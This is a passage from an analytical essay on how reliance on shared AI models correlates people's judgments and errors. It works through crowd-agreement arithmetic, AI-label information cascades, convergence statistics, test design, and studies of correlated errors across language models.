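The same arithmetic applies to people who read a model's answer and decide whether to accept it. As an invented example, suppose a user accepts a right answer 95 per cent of the time and a wrong one 60 per cent of the time. One acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. If the columnist started at even odds, she should now be 61 per cent sure that the answer is right. If ten users accept it and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds rise by a factor of (0.95/0.60)^10, or about 99, and she can be 99 per cent sure.

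Now suppose that the users share a blind spot. Half of the model's wrong answers are wrong because of an omission that none of these people would notice, so they accept those answers as readily as right ones, 95 per cent of the time. The other wrong answers contain faults that they can see, and they accept only 25 per cent of those. Each user still accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers overall, so a test of individuals would give the same figures as before. But the likelihood ratio for n acceptances is now

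0.95ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.25ⁿ),

and it never exceeds 2.

| Users who accept, with no refusals | Likelihood ratio, unrelated mistakes | Likelihood ratio, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 99 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | over 10¹⁹⁹ | 2.00 |

The first few acceptances nearly rule out the faults that these people can see. After that, the answer can be wrong only because of the omission, which more acceptances from the same people do not help to detect. If a share b of wrong answers falls in the blind spot, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b, however large the crowd is. Starting from even odds, the columnist would be 61 per cent sure after the first acceptance and 67 per cent sure after a thousand.

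Adding one person with a different blind spot would help more. If this person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as the others but makes unrelated mistakes, their acceptance raises the ratio from 2 to about 3.2, an increase of 58 per cent. The last nine of the original ten people together raised it by only 26 per cent. Barnett adds that agreement can be worth even more than it would be between independent people. If two people have complementary skills and never miss the same mistake, any answer they both accept must be right.

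*Value of independence between experts* makes the related argument that a group of experts is less likely to accept a hypothesis in error if it covers a wider range of critical viewpoints. The columnist might learn more about the promise from one hospice nurse who has watched people make such promises than from the next five hundred users of the model.

She might also learn from the hundred who disagreed. She can infer little from their number, since some people reject right answers too, and a few dozen refusals are normal in a crowd this size. But if one of them explained in writing that people extract such promises because they will not be there to insist on them, she could assess that argument directly instead of inferring its quality from a count.

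The 95 and the 60 per cent are hard to measure on questions without an answer key, but researchers could run a rough test without knowing the right answers. One group of users could read the model's best case that the promise still binds, and another group its best case that the promise does not. One of the two conclusions must be wrong. If users accepted both about equally often over many such questions, their acceptance would carry no information about which conclusion was right.

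### Agreement produced by a good argument

Someone might object that the nine hundred were convinced by an argument they read rather than deferring to anyone, and that this is how people ought to come to agree. Nobody worries that mathematicians all learned from the same proof that there are infinitely many primes.

The objection is correct about convergence. If the argument is sound, people who accept it end up with a true belief, and it does no harm that they all got it from the same place. But the columnist wants to know whether their agreement is a reason to think the argument sound. She doesn't need the nine hundred if she can judge the argument herself. Otherwise, the likelihood ratio determines how much evidence their agreement provides. When a person changes sides after hearing an argument, Barnett compares how likely that person was to accept a good argument with how likely they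 were to accept a bad one. If a charming speaker would have won Chad over in either case, Chad's conversion is very weak evidence that the argument is good.

Agreement in mathematics is reassuring because those two probabilities are far apart. A careful reader can check a proof line by line. If such a reader accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of faulty ones, one acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 19. A second acceptance, from an equally reliable reader who makes unrelated mistakes, raises the factor to 361. An argument about the promise is harder to check, because it can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true, and a line-by-line reading will not reveal the omission.

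Omissions matter in most arguments about how to act, because people weigh considerations against each other to reach the conclusion, and a further consideration can reverse it. The model's answer about the bypass, for example, misled the town even though it contained no false figures. A defender of the nine hundred could answer that a conclusion that follows from true premises is true whatever else the argument leaves out, but that holds only for deductive arguments.

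Skilful writing makes the problem worse. If a model presents a wrong answer so well that users accept it 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, one acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.06. Ten acceptances from users whose mistakes are unrelated then multiply the odds by 1.7, compared with 99 at the 60 per cent rate. Their agreement is weak evidence, even though they are independent, because bad arguments persuade them nearly as often as good ones.

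### When people can see each other's judgments

The thousand people decided alone, but on social media or in a meeting people also see what others concluded. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1990s as information cascades. In a cascade, people sensibly follow those who judged before them, so their judgments no longer reveal what they privately thought. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI model to the standard cascade setup.

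In their model, users of a platform judge one after another whether a news story is real or fake, and at the start both are equally likely. Each user has three pieces of evidence:

- a private impression of the story, which is right with probability q, independently of other people's impressions;
- a label from an AI system, which is right with probability a and is the same for everyone;
- the judgments of earlier users, but not their private impressions.

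A rational user combines these by adding log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. A signal that is right with probability x shifts the total by L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), upwards if it favours "real" and downwards if it favours "fake". The user's total is

± L(a) + (evidence from earlier judgments) ± L(q),

and the user judges the story real if the total is positive.

If people's impressions are right 70 per cent of the time, L(q) is 0.85, and if an AI label is right 85 per cent of the time, L(a) is 1.73. When the label marks a story as real but the first user's impression is that it is fake, the total is 1.73 − 0.85 = 0.88. This is positive, so the user judges the story real. The user would have made the same judgment if their impression had agreed with the label, so the second user learns nothing from it. The second user is therefore in the same position as the first and also follows the label,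 as does everyone after that. Even if a thousand people judge the story, their public judgments reveal none of their own impressions.

This requires a to be at least as large as q, a condition Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. When it holds, users who know both accuracies follow the label, just as Cato and Inoue's rational voters follow a leader who is right more often than they are.

With a weaker label, people can still go by their own impressions, at least for a while. If the label is right 60 per cent of the time, L(a) is only 0.41, and the first user goes by their own impression. If that impression agrees with the label, the public evidence rises to 1.25, which no single impression can outweigh, so everyone from the second user on follows the label. If it disagrees, the public evidence falls to −0.44, and the second user also goes by their own impression. A second disagreement starts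 a cascade against the label, while an agreement returns the public evidence to 0.41.

With the weaker label, the crowd settles on the right answer 89 per cent of the time when the label is right and 62 per cent of the time when it is wrong. With the stronger label, it does so 100 per cent of the time when the label is right and never when it is wrong. A small gain in the label's accuracy can therefore make the crowd less accurate, as with Cato and Inoue's leader. Under Lu and colleagues' formulas, a label that is right 69 per cent of the time makes the crowd right about 80 per cent of the time. Raising the label's accuracy to 71 per cent takes it past the Gateway, and the crowd is then right only 71 per cent of the time. The crowd's accuracy returns to its earlier level only when the label is right about 80 per cent of the time.

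Someone who sees only the judgments can badly overestimate what agreement is worth. If ten users agree after seeing the 85 per cent label, an onlooker who treats each judgment as an independent impression, as Condorcet's theorem requires, multiplies 7/3 by itself ten times and gets odds of about 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are 5.7 to 1, the same as for the label alone. With the weaker label, agreement from the start gives odds of only 3.5 to 1, even if thousands of people take part.

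### The model and real people

Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 538 participants and 40 news stories. In each of its 480 sequences, eleven people judged a story one after another. Participants saw no AI label in a third of the sequences, saw the label before forming an impression in another third, and saw it afterwards in the rest. The label was right on 75 per cent of the stories. People's own impressions were right about 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

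Perfectly rational participants who knew these figures would all have followed the label. In fact, the first person in a sequence agreed with it about 65 per cent of the time. All eleven agreed with it in 4 per cent of sequences where the label came first and in 12 per cent of those where it came later.

The label still had a strong effect on groups. When it was wrong, the majority reached the right answer in 33 to 38 per cent of sequences, compared with roughly 54 per cent in groups without a label. When it was right, the majority was right in 71 per cent. Across all the stories, groups with a label were right about 62 per cent of the time, so the label helped overall, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always following it. When people's own impressions are this poor, an observer loses little information if a shared source overrides them.

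From the participants' choices, Lu and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each kind of evidence. When the label came after the private impression, it counted about half as much as the impression and as much as 3.5 judgments by earlier participants. When it came first, it counted as much as 6.1 earlier judgments. That fits the common advice to form an opinion before asking an AI. (Given how poor people's impressions were, a rational participant would have treated the label as worth about 18 of them.)

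Participants varied widely around the average. About 46 per cent relied much more on their own impression than on the label. About 20 per cent gave the label at least as much weight as their impression, which is enough for them to follow it at once. The remaining third did not clearly fit either description. Someone who sees a run of judgments that match the label cannot tell which kind of person made them.

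People in the experiment also shared errors that did not come from the AI. Agreement with the label ranged from 12 per cent on one story to 100 per cent on another, and about a third of the groups decided against the label, whether or not it was right. Some stories evidently gave many people the same first impression, although the model assumes that impressions are independent. The weights come from a single experiment in which each story had a label but no explanation, so they may not apply to a chatbot that gives reasons and answers objections.

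### Onlookers who know about the model

Onlookers can allow for shared use of a model when they judge how much agreement is worth. Suppose that half of a crowd adopts the answer of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, while the rest judge for themselves and are right 70 per cent of the time. Ten people chosen at random all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Each is right 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. An onlooker who starts from even odds and assumes the ten are independent multiplies ten 3s together and gets odds of about 59,000 to 1 that the answer is right. An onlooker who knows that half the crowd uses the model, but not which half, should get about 58 to 1. If nine-tenths of the crowd use the model, the odds fall to about 6 to 1.

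This kind of discounting could help a crowd whose members judge in turn. A long run of identical judgments is evidence for the answer, but also evidence that the model gave it and many of the earlier people repeated it. A rational person who has not consulted the model therefore has reason to trust their own impression for longer than in an ordinary cascade. As long as such people do so, their judgments add new information to the record.

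How much this helps depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is less accurate than people's own impressions, its users will go along with a run of matching judgments sooner than anyone else, and their judgments will then no longer reveal even the model's answer. If the model is much more accurate, a user who gets a different answer from it will go against the run. Others can infer that only someone using the model would be confident enough to do that, so they follow, and from then on the crowd is wrong exactly when the model is.

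The users Lu and colleagues imagine already discount in this way. They know that everyone saw the same label, and they give no weight to judgments made after a cascade has begun. This does not prevent the cascade, because the label alone outweighs their own impressions. Discounting protects onlookers from overconfidence and also protects people who have not consulted the model, but it does little for those who have.

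Real people may not discount agreement at all when it comes from a shared source. In the experiment, participants gave one earlier judgment 0.12 times the weight of a private impression when there was no AI label, and 0.15 times when the label came after the impression. In the second case, the earlier participants had all seen the same label, so their agreement was worth less, and the weight should have fallen if participants had allowed for this. The experiment did not test this directly, and the estimates cannot separate belief from conformity, so some participants may have gone along with the others without taking their judgments as evidence.

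## How convergence across users is measured

Anyone who wants to discount agreement among a model's users needs to estimate how similar the model has made their conclusions or errors. Many statistics could be used for this. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, a paper about programs that vote on how to label an item, compares ten just for answers scored right or wrong, and finds no generally accepted definition of diversity. Two statistics can move in opposite directions on the same data, so it matters which one a study reports.

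### Spread

For numerical answers, the simplest measure is a ratio:

variance of the answers with AI / variance of the answers without AI.

A ratio below 1 means convergence. If the residents' guesses about the bypass have an SD of 20 percentage points without the model and 4 with it, the variances are 400 and 16, so the ratio is 16/400, or 0.04. One resident who types 500 instead of 50 can greatly distort the ratio. Like any measure of spread, it also doesn't show whether the guesses moved toward the truth or whether they all share an error, such as the sixty pounds that the man at the gate added to every guess at the cattle show.

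The spread of answers can also shrink sharply while their shared error barely changes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of copies of one language model estimate quantities that nobody can look up. Three rounds of debate cut the spread within teams by 93 per cent, but the variance of the error that all copies shared changed by less than 1 per cent.

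A variance test can miss convergence among users if it uses crowd medians instead of individual answers. Spiro compared the variance of forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no difference, but each of those forecasts was the median of a crowd. If every forecaster had moved to the median, the medians would have stayed the same, and so would the test result.

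Where people start with a leaning, researchers can measure the gap between the two camps. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked participants which way they leaned before some of them chatted with an AI, and defined

gap = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down.

The effect of the AI is the gap between the two camps' averages among people who chatted with it, minus the same gap among people who did not. The second group is needed because some people drift from their first leaning even without AI. If the camps average 70 and 30 on a hundred-point scale without AI and 60 and 40 with it, the gap halves from 40 to 20.

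The gap between two camps can shrink without people becoming more alike overall. When the camps are of equal size, the total variance is the variance within the camps plus the square of half the gap. Suppose the AI narrows the gap from 40 points to 20 but raises the variance within the camps from 400 to 700. The total variance is then 800 both before and after. A model that instead pushes everyone up by 15 points leaves the gap at 40, although it has given all of them the same new error.

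### Agreement

When answers fall into categories, the natural measure of convergence is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer. If eight of ten people say yes and two say no, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 64 per cent.

Greater accuracy alone raises the rate of agreement. Two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and err independently on a yes-or-no question, agree 52 per cent of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent judges who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Between these two cases, the chance that both are wrong falls from 16 per cent to 0.25 per cent. So if a model merely makes people more accurate, they will appear more alike in a study that counts agreements and less alike in one that counts shared errors.

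Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this when they compared the mistakes of people and image-recognition programs. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. For two people with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means that they agree as often as independent judges of their accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two users agree in this sense on 92 questions out of 100. If each is right on 90, the expected figure is 82, and κ is 10/18, or 0.56. If each is right on 96, the expected figure is 92.3, and κ is slightly negative. The same raw agreement is strong evidence of common errors for one pair and no evidence for the other.

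Because error consistency looks only at right and wrong, it treats two people as agreeing if one dates a bridge to 1920, the other to 1950, and both are mistaken. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count such a pair as disagreeing. With k answer options, and wrong answers equally likely, the expected agreement becomes

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

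Two users who are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions should match on 52 per cent of them by chance. If they match on 76 per cent, the adjusted score is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option, which human users do not supply.)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also measures convergence on wrong answers alone, as how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match one time in three on four-option questions, and 12.7% of the time on a set where most questions had ten options.

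Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80 per cent of the unaided people who miss a question pick the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, any two of them will match 66 per cent of the time, even with no common source. The measure also does not capture how often two people err together. A pair who are both wrong on only one question score 100 per cent if they chose the same wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, every pair who are both wrong at least once score 100 per cent, because there is only one wrong answer.

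### Shared errors

With numerical answers, errors have a direction, and the error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient of two people's signed errors over many questions:

r = Σ(e₁ − ē₁)(e₂ − ē₂) / √[Σ(e₁ − ē₁)² × Σ(e₂ − ē₂)²].

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two people's errors on a question, and ē₁ and ē₂ are their average errors across all questions. If one person's errors on four questions are +10, −5, +20 and −25, and the other's are +5, −10, +15 and −10, the correlation r between their errors is 0.90.

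The formula subtracts each person's average error, so a bias that is the same on every question drops out. Had the man at the gate told everyone to add sixty pounds to every ox in the show, the competitors' errors could still have a correlation of zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore split each error into three parts:

error = overall bias + extra error shared on this question + individual remainder.

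If A is the variance of the error that answers share, and B is the variance of the error specific to each answer, the correlation between two answers is A/(A + B). The average of N answers has a mean squared error of (overall bias)² + A + B/N, so adding people reduces only B/N. A study that reports the correlation without the overall bias can miss the larger source of error.

When people forecast whether an event will happen, their errors correlate highly even if they work independently, for a different reason. Spiro computes each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so everyone's error includes the same outcome. If two people who know nothing write down unrelated probabilities, averaging 50 per cent with an SD of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A high correlation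 on such questions therefore means little unless it is compared with the correlation for independent forecasters of the same skill.

Convergence can also be measured without averaging over pairs, for example by counting how many people share each error. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a common-error index for medical trainees who classified lung scans with or without help from an AI. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, the researchers counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, then averaged these counts for that trainee. If a trainee got two scans wrong, and five others also got the first wrong and six the second, the trainee's index is 5.5.

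The index depends on the size of the group and falls as accuracy rises. If n people err independently at a rate q on equally hard questions, its expected value is (n − 1)q. The 84 trainees who never had AI were wrong on 32 per cent of scans, which gives an expected index of about 27, but their actual index was 47.1. Trainees who had the AI only while they were learning, and then read the scans alone, had an index of 41.3. Their index was lower mainly because they made fewer errors. It was 1.72 times its expected value, close to the 1.76 for the trainees who never had AI.

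For the same trainees, the dependence penalty went up, from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points. He and colleagues computed it for committees of three that decide by majority. With independent errors, such a committee is right with probability

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁(1 − p₂)p₃ + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃,

and the penalty is this figure minus the committee's real accuracy. For the three reviewers who are each right on six questions out of ten, and whose majority can score anywhere from four to nine, the penalty can lie anywhere from about −25 to 25 points.

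The penalty also depends on accuracy. If three people always give the same answer, the penalty is 4.8 points when they are right 60 per cent of the time, 9.6 points at 80 per cent and 4.3 points at 95 per cent. A committee whose members improve from 80 to 95 per cent can therefore more than halve its penalty even though they still always give the same answer. Larger committees of identical members have larger penalties, so penalties are not comparable between committees that differ in accuracy or size.

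### Distinct answers and similar texts

Some questions have many possible answers, such as what the council should do about traffic instead of building the bypass. A common summary is the effective number of distinct answers:

exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of people who give answer i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the answers. (The effective number of judges is a different quantity, despite the similar name.) If ten proposals are equally popular, the result is 10. If two proposals each have half the residents behind them, it is 2.

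The effective number of proposals is about 2 both when a town splits evenly between two proposals and when 87 out of 100 residents make the same proposal and the other 13 each make a different one. To distinguish such cases, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of the most popular answer. The effective number depends on which replies are counted, too. When the researchers asked language models for metaphors about time, it was 6.2 if they included replies that offered several metaphors, and 1.9 if they kept only replies that committed to one.

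Entropy measures how varied answers are, whether or not they are correct. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, instead measure coverage, the share of all valid answers that appear. When repeatedly asked to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list, though every answer was valid. The paper applies coverage to models, but it would also suit users. Suppose ten considerations bear on the bypass. Without a model, each resident mentions three, and together they mention all ten. If they use the same model and all mention the same five, each resident is better informed, but the town's coverage falls by half. Coverage is difficult to measure because whoever lists the valid considerations may overlook the same ones as the residents.

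For longer texts, many studies let a program do the comparing. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, placing texts with related meanings close together, and the cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. For instance, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

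Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this overlap affects similarity scores while disputing a paper on the sameness of model outputs. That paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter null baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, a threshold the earlier paper had used for convergence.

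Real same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the baseline did not explain all of the similarity. But the baseline came from models' answers and may include a style that people don't share. A study of users would need a baseline that measures how similar people's answers to the same prompt are when they work without a model. Even then, similar prose could accompany opposite conclusions, as in the two polished letters to the council.

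### Hard questions

People who have never met and use no AI will still err together on a trick question. Engineers ran into this when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed why separately written programs may fail together. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their idea, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails is higher for some inputs than for others. For people, let θ be the chance that someone gets a particular question wrong. If people err independently on each question, the chance that two of them both get a randomly chosen question wrong is

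average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 10 per cent error rate, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent error rate. The average error rate is 30 per cent, so ignoring differences in difficulty, we would expect two people to both be wrong 9 per cent of the time. They are actually both wrong 13 per cent of the time, and their error consistency is 0.19, even though neither has influenced the other. A faulty answer key also raises error consistency, because everyone who gives the right answer then appears to make the same mistake.

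In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large sets of language models' answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer from the respondent's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlations between models shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

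But the researchers had to estimate question difficulty from the same answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that those models all missed looked extremely hard, and the correlation nearly vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a baseline with enough free parameters can explain any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing several baselines on theoretical grounds and reporting whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

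Studies of users face the same problem. When the model is wrong on a question, that question becomes hard for everyone who consults the model, so a difficulty score computed from those users would include the effect the study is looking for. Fortuna and Bertalanič's copies are an extreme case. Over the whole set of questions, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.91, but after subtracting the average error on each question, the errors of two teammates were practically uncorrelated. To separate a question's difficulty from the model's influence, researchers need to know how people do on it without the model.

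### What one person's record leaves out

Suppose a model gives a hundred people the same ten wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and each person catches six. They might all catch the same six, or the catches might be spread evenly, so that sixty people catch each wrong answer.

| | Everyone catches the same six | Catches spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate per person | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy per person | 60% | 60% |
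| Pairs who give the same answer | 100% | 52% |
| Questions the majority gets right | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Asking people how free they felt wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since people in both were equally free to override the model and did so equally often. Grading their reasoning wouldn't help, because a grader can give full marks to a hundred essays that all weigh the same four considerations well.

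In experiments, individual-level measures have improved while population-level measures moved in the other direction or showed convergence. He and colleagues' trainees who learned with AI became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, but their dependence penalty rose. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more accurate on questions with a right answer and more confident of their choices, while the gap between the camps narrowed. (That narrowing may have been entirely to the good, which is why a study needs to report accuracy next to convergence.)

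### The design of a decisive test

The first experiment by He and colleagues comes close to what a decisive test needs. They randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups of 84, one of which never had AI, and everyone classified the same 30 scans. The AI was wrong on five of them. Giving everyone the same scans makes it possible to see which trainees made the same errors. Without random assignment, the people who used AI might have been more alike to begin with. The group without AI provides a baseline for how hard the scans are and how often people ordinarily agree.

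The comparison group must not use AI, which is becoming hard to ensure online. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers for a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected that models had written most of them.

The experiment had no group whose members used different AI systems. Comparing users of one model with unaided people shows the effect of taking advice, but not how much of that effect comes from taking the same advice. In the earlier example, a hundred people each moved halfway to one model's answer, and their typical individual error was 5.6, while the error of their average was 2.5. If they had used five equally accurate models with unrelated errors, with twenty people using each, the typical individual error would still be 5.6, but the error of their average would be 1.2. Real models' errors are related, so the difference would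 probably be smaller. An experiment with all three groups could measure it.

Each arm needs many people, because population-level measures are noisy in small groups. It also needs many questions, because a hundred thousand people who ask one model the same question provide only one observation of that model's error. Spiro's comparison of forecasts before and after ChatGPT covered 179 questions and had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be adequate, but judging by the study's standard error, it would take roughly 1,300 to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

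A test needs enough questions that the model is known to get wrong or to answer with something important left out. If a model is right on 38 of 40 questions, only two can show whether its mistakes spread to users. But a test made up mostly of the model's failures would exaggerate the harm, so researchers should report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Readers could then weight them by how often the model errs in ordinary use.

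Researchers also need to name their main outcome before they collect any data, and it should be a population-level measure. This should be the variance of the answers if the questions have no answer key, or the correlation of errors together with any overall bias if they do. Otherwise, researchers could pick the result they prefer afterwards. For example, one analyst could report that common errors fell by an eighth among He and colleagues' trainees who learned with AI, while another could report that the dependence penalty rose by a quarter in the same group.

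## Evidence from the models: how alike their answers and errors are

Many people could rely on AI and still err independently if the answers they got were wrong in unrelated ways. Two residents who ask about the bypass in different words may get different replies, and a third may use another company's model. Researchers can test whether models repeat the same errors by collecting many answers to the same questions and comparing them, without involving any users.

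### Many answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a direct test in November 2026 with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 problems. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12 to 34 per cent of the problems, and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30 to 63 per cent.

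Averaging answers from the same model cancelled little of their error. Across the problems, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, which makes thirty answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 per cent. It would have reduced the error by at least 74 per cent if the answers to each problem had been equally likely to be too high or too low.

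In effect, each model had its own wrong answer to each problem, and its replies scattered around that answer. The shared error was about three times as large as the scatter. The figure depends on the questions. On a small set about counting objects in containers, the correlation was 0.73. The models were small by current standards and answered without extended reasoning, so the numbers for a popular chatbot could differ.

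Developers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, which makes less likely words appear more often. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, the spread of answers grew more than fourfold, but they stayed centred on the same wrong number, and the error of a ten-answer average changed by about 1 per cent at most. Two neighbours comparing such replies would see different figures and could easily mistake them for independent estimates.

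Rewording a question changes the answers more than repeating it does, though not reliably. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. About 95 per cent of the answers to the tree request were oak, with or without the instruction to use one word. But without that instruction, the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30 per cent of answers were diamond, and when he asked a smaller group of models for "a precious stone", 88 per cent were. Even when asked for an unusual fruit, the models answered durian 44 per cent of the time. These figures pool many models, but they suggest that people who word a question differently may just split into a few groups, each with its own standard answer.

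Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with wording meant to produce variety. They asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics, and in one version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent, excluding answers that fitted no single idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. People asking about a bypass are unlikely to word their questions this way.

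Personalization might matter more than wording, because many chatbots now draw on a user's earlier conversations. A resident who often asks about cycling might get an answer about the bypass that mentions cyclists, while a shopkeeper might get one that mentions passing trade. The two answers would then leave out different things. Or the model might adjust only its tone and examples, and leave out the new journeys for everyone. None of these experiments gave the models a user's history, so they cannot show which happens. A researcher could test this by asking the same question from many accounts with different histories and comparing which considerations the replies mention.

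### Wrong answers across companies

Using different models should help if their errors are unrelated. Kim and colleagues tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

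Tempting wrong options inflate both figures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often other models choose the same wrong option on each question. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared. Users of different models still get the same wrong answer when an option is tempting, but they might have chosen it without AI too.

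Voting across models suffers in either case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98 per cent, but the vote could not pick it out. (Part of the shortfall must come from giving weaker models an equal vote.)

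Choosing models from different families, meaning lines of models with a common design and origin, reduces the correlation somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both accept one is

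p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Besides using the models' written answers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the formula implies that both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time at the higher correlation and 8.2 per cent at the lower. Keeping the higher correlation but reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent would lower the figure to 6.8 per cent. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller than the calculated one. Joint acceptance fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

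The Fermi problems gave a similar result. The errors in two different models' answers correlated at 0.59, so thirty answers with that correlation would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the team's error was 6.6 per cent lower than the average error of teams made up of copies of just one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A town whose residents use five models would therefore be a little better off than one that shares an average model, but probably no better off than one that shares the best.

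A second model is also a weak check on the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

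Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If twenty employers chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. The simulation shows that the models agree, but it doesn't measure how much of that agreement is mistaken.

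### Forecasts

In the first of three studies, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. By the usual formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was still 0.78 after removing the 27 per cent of questions where this seemed likely.

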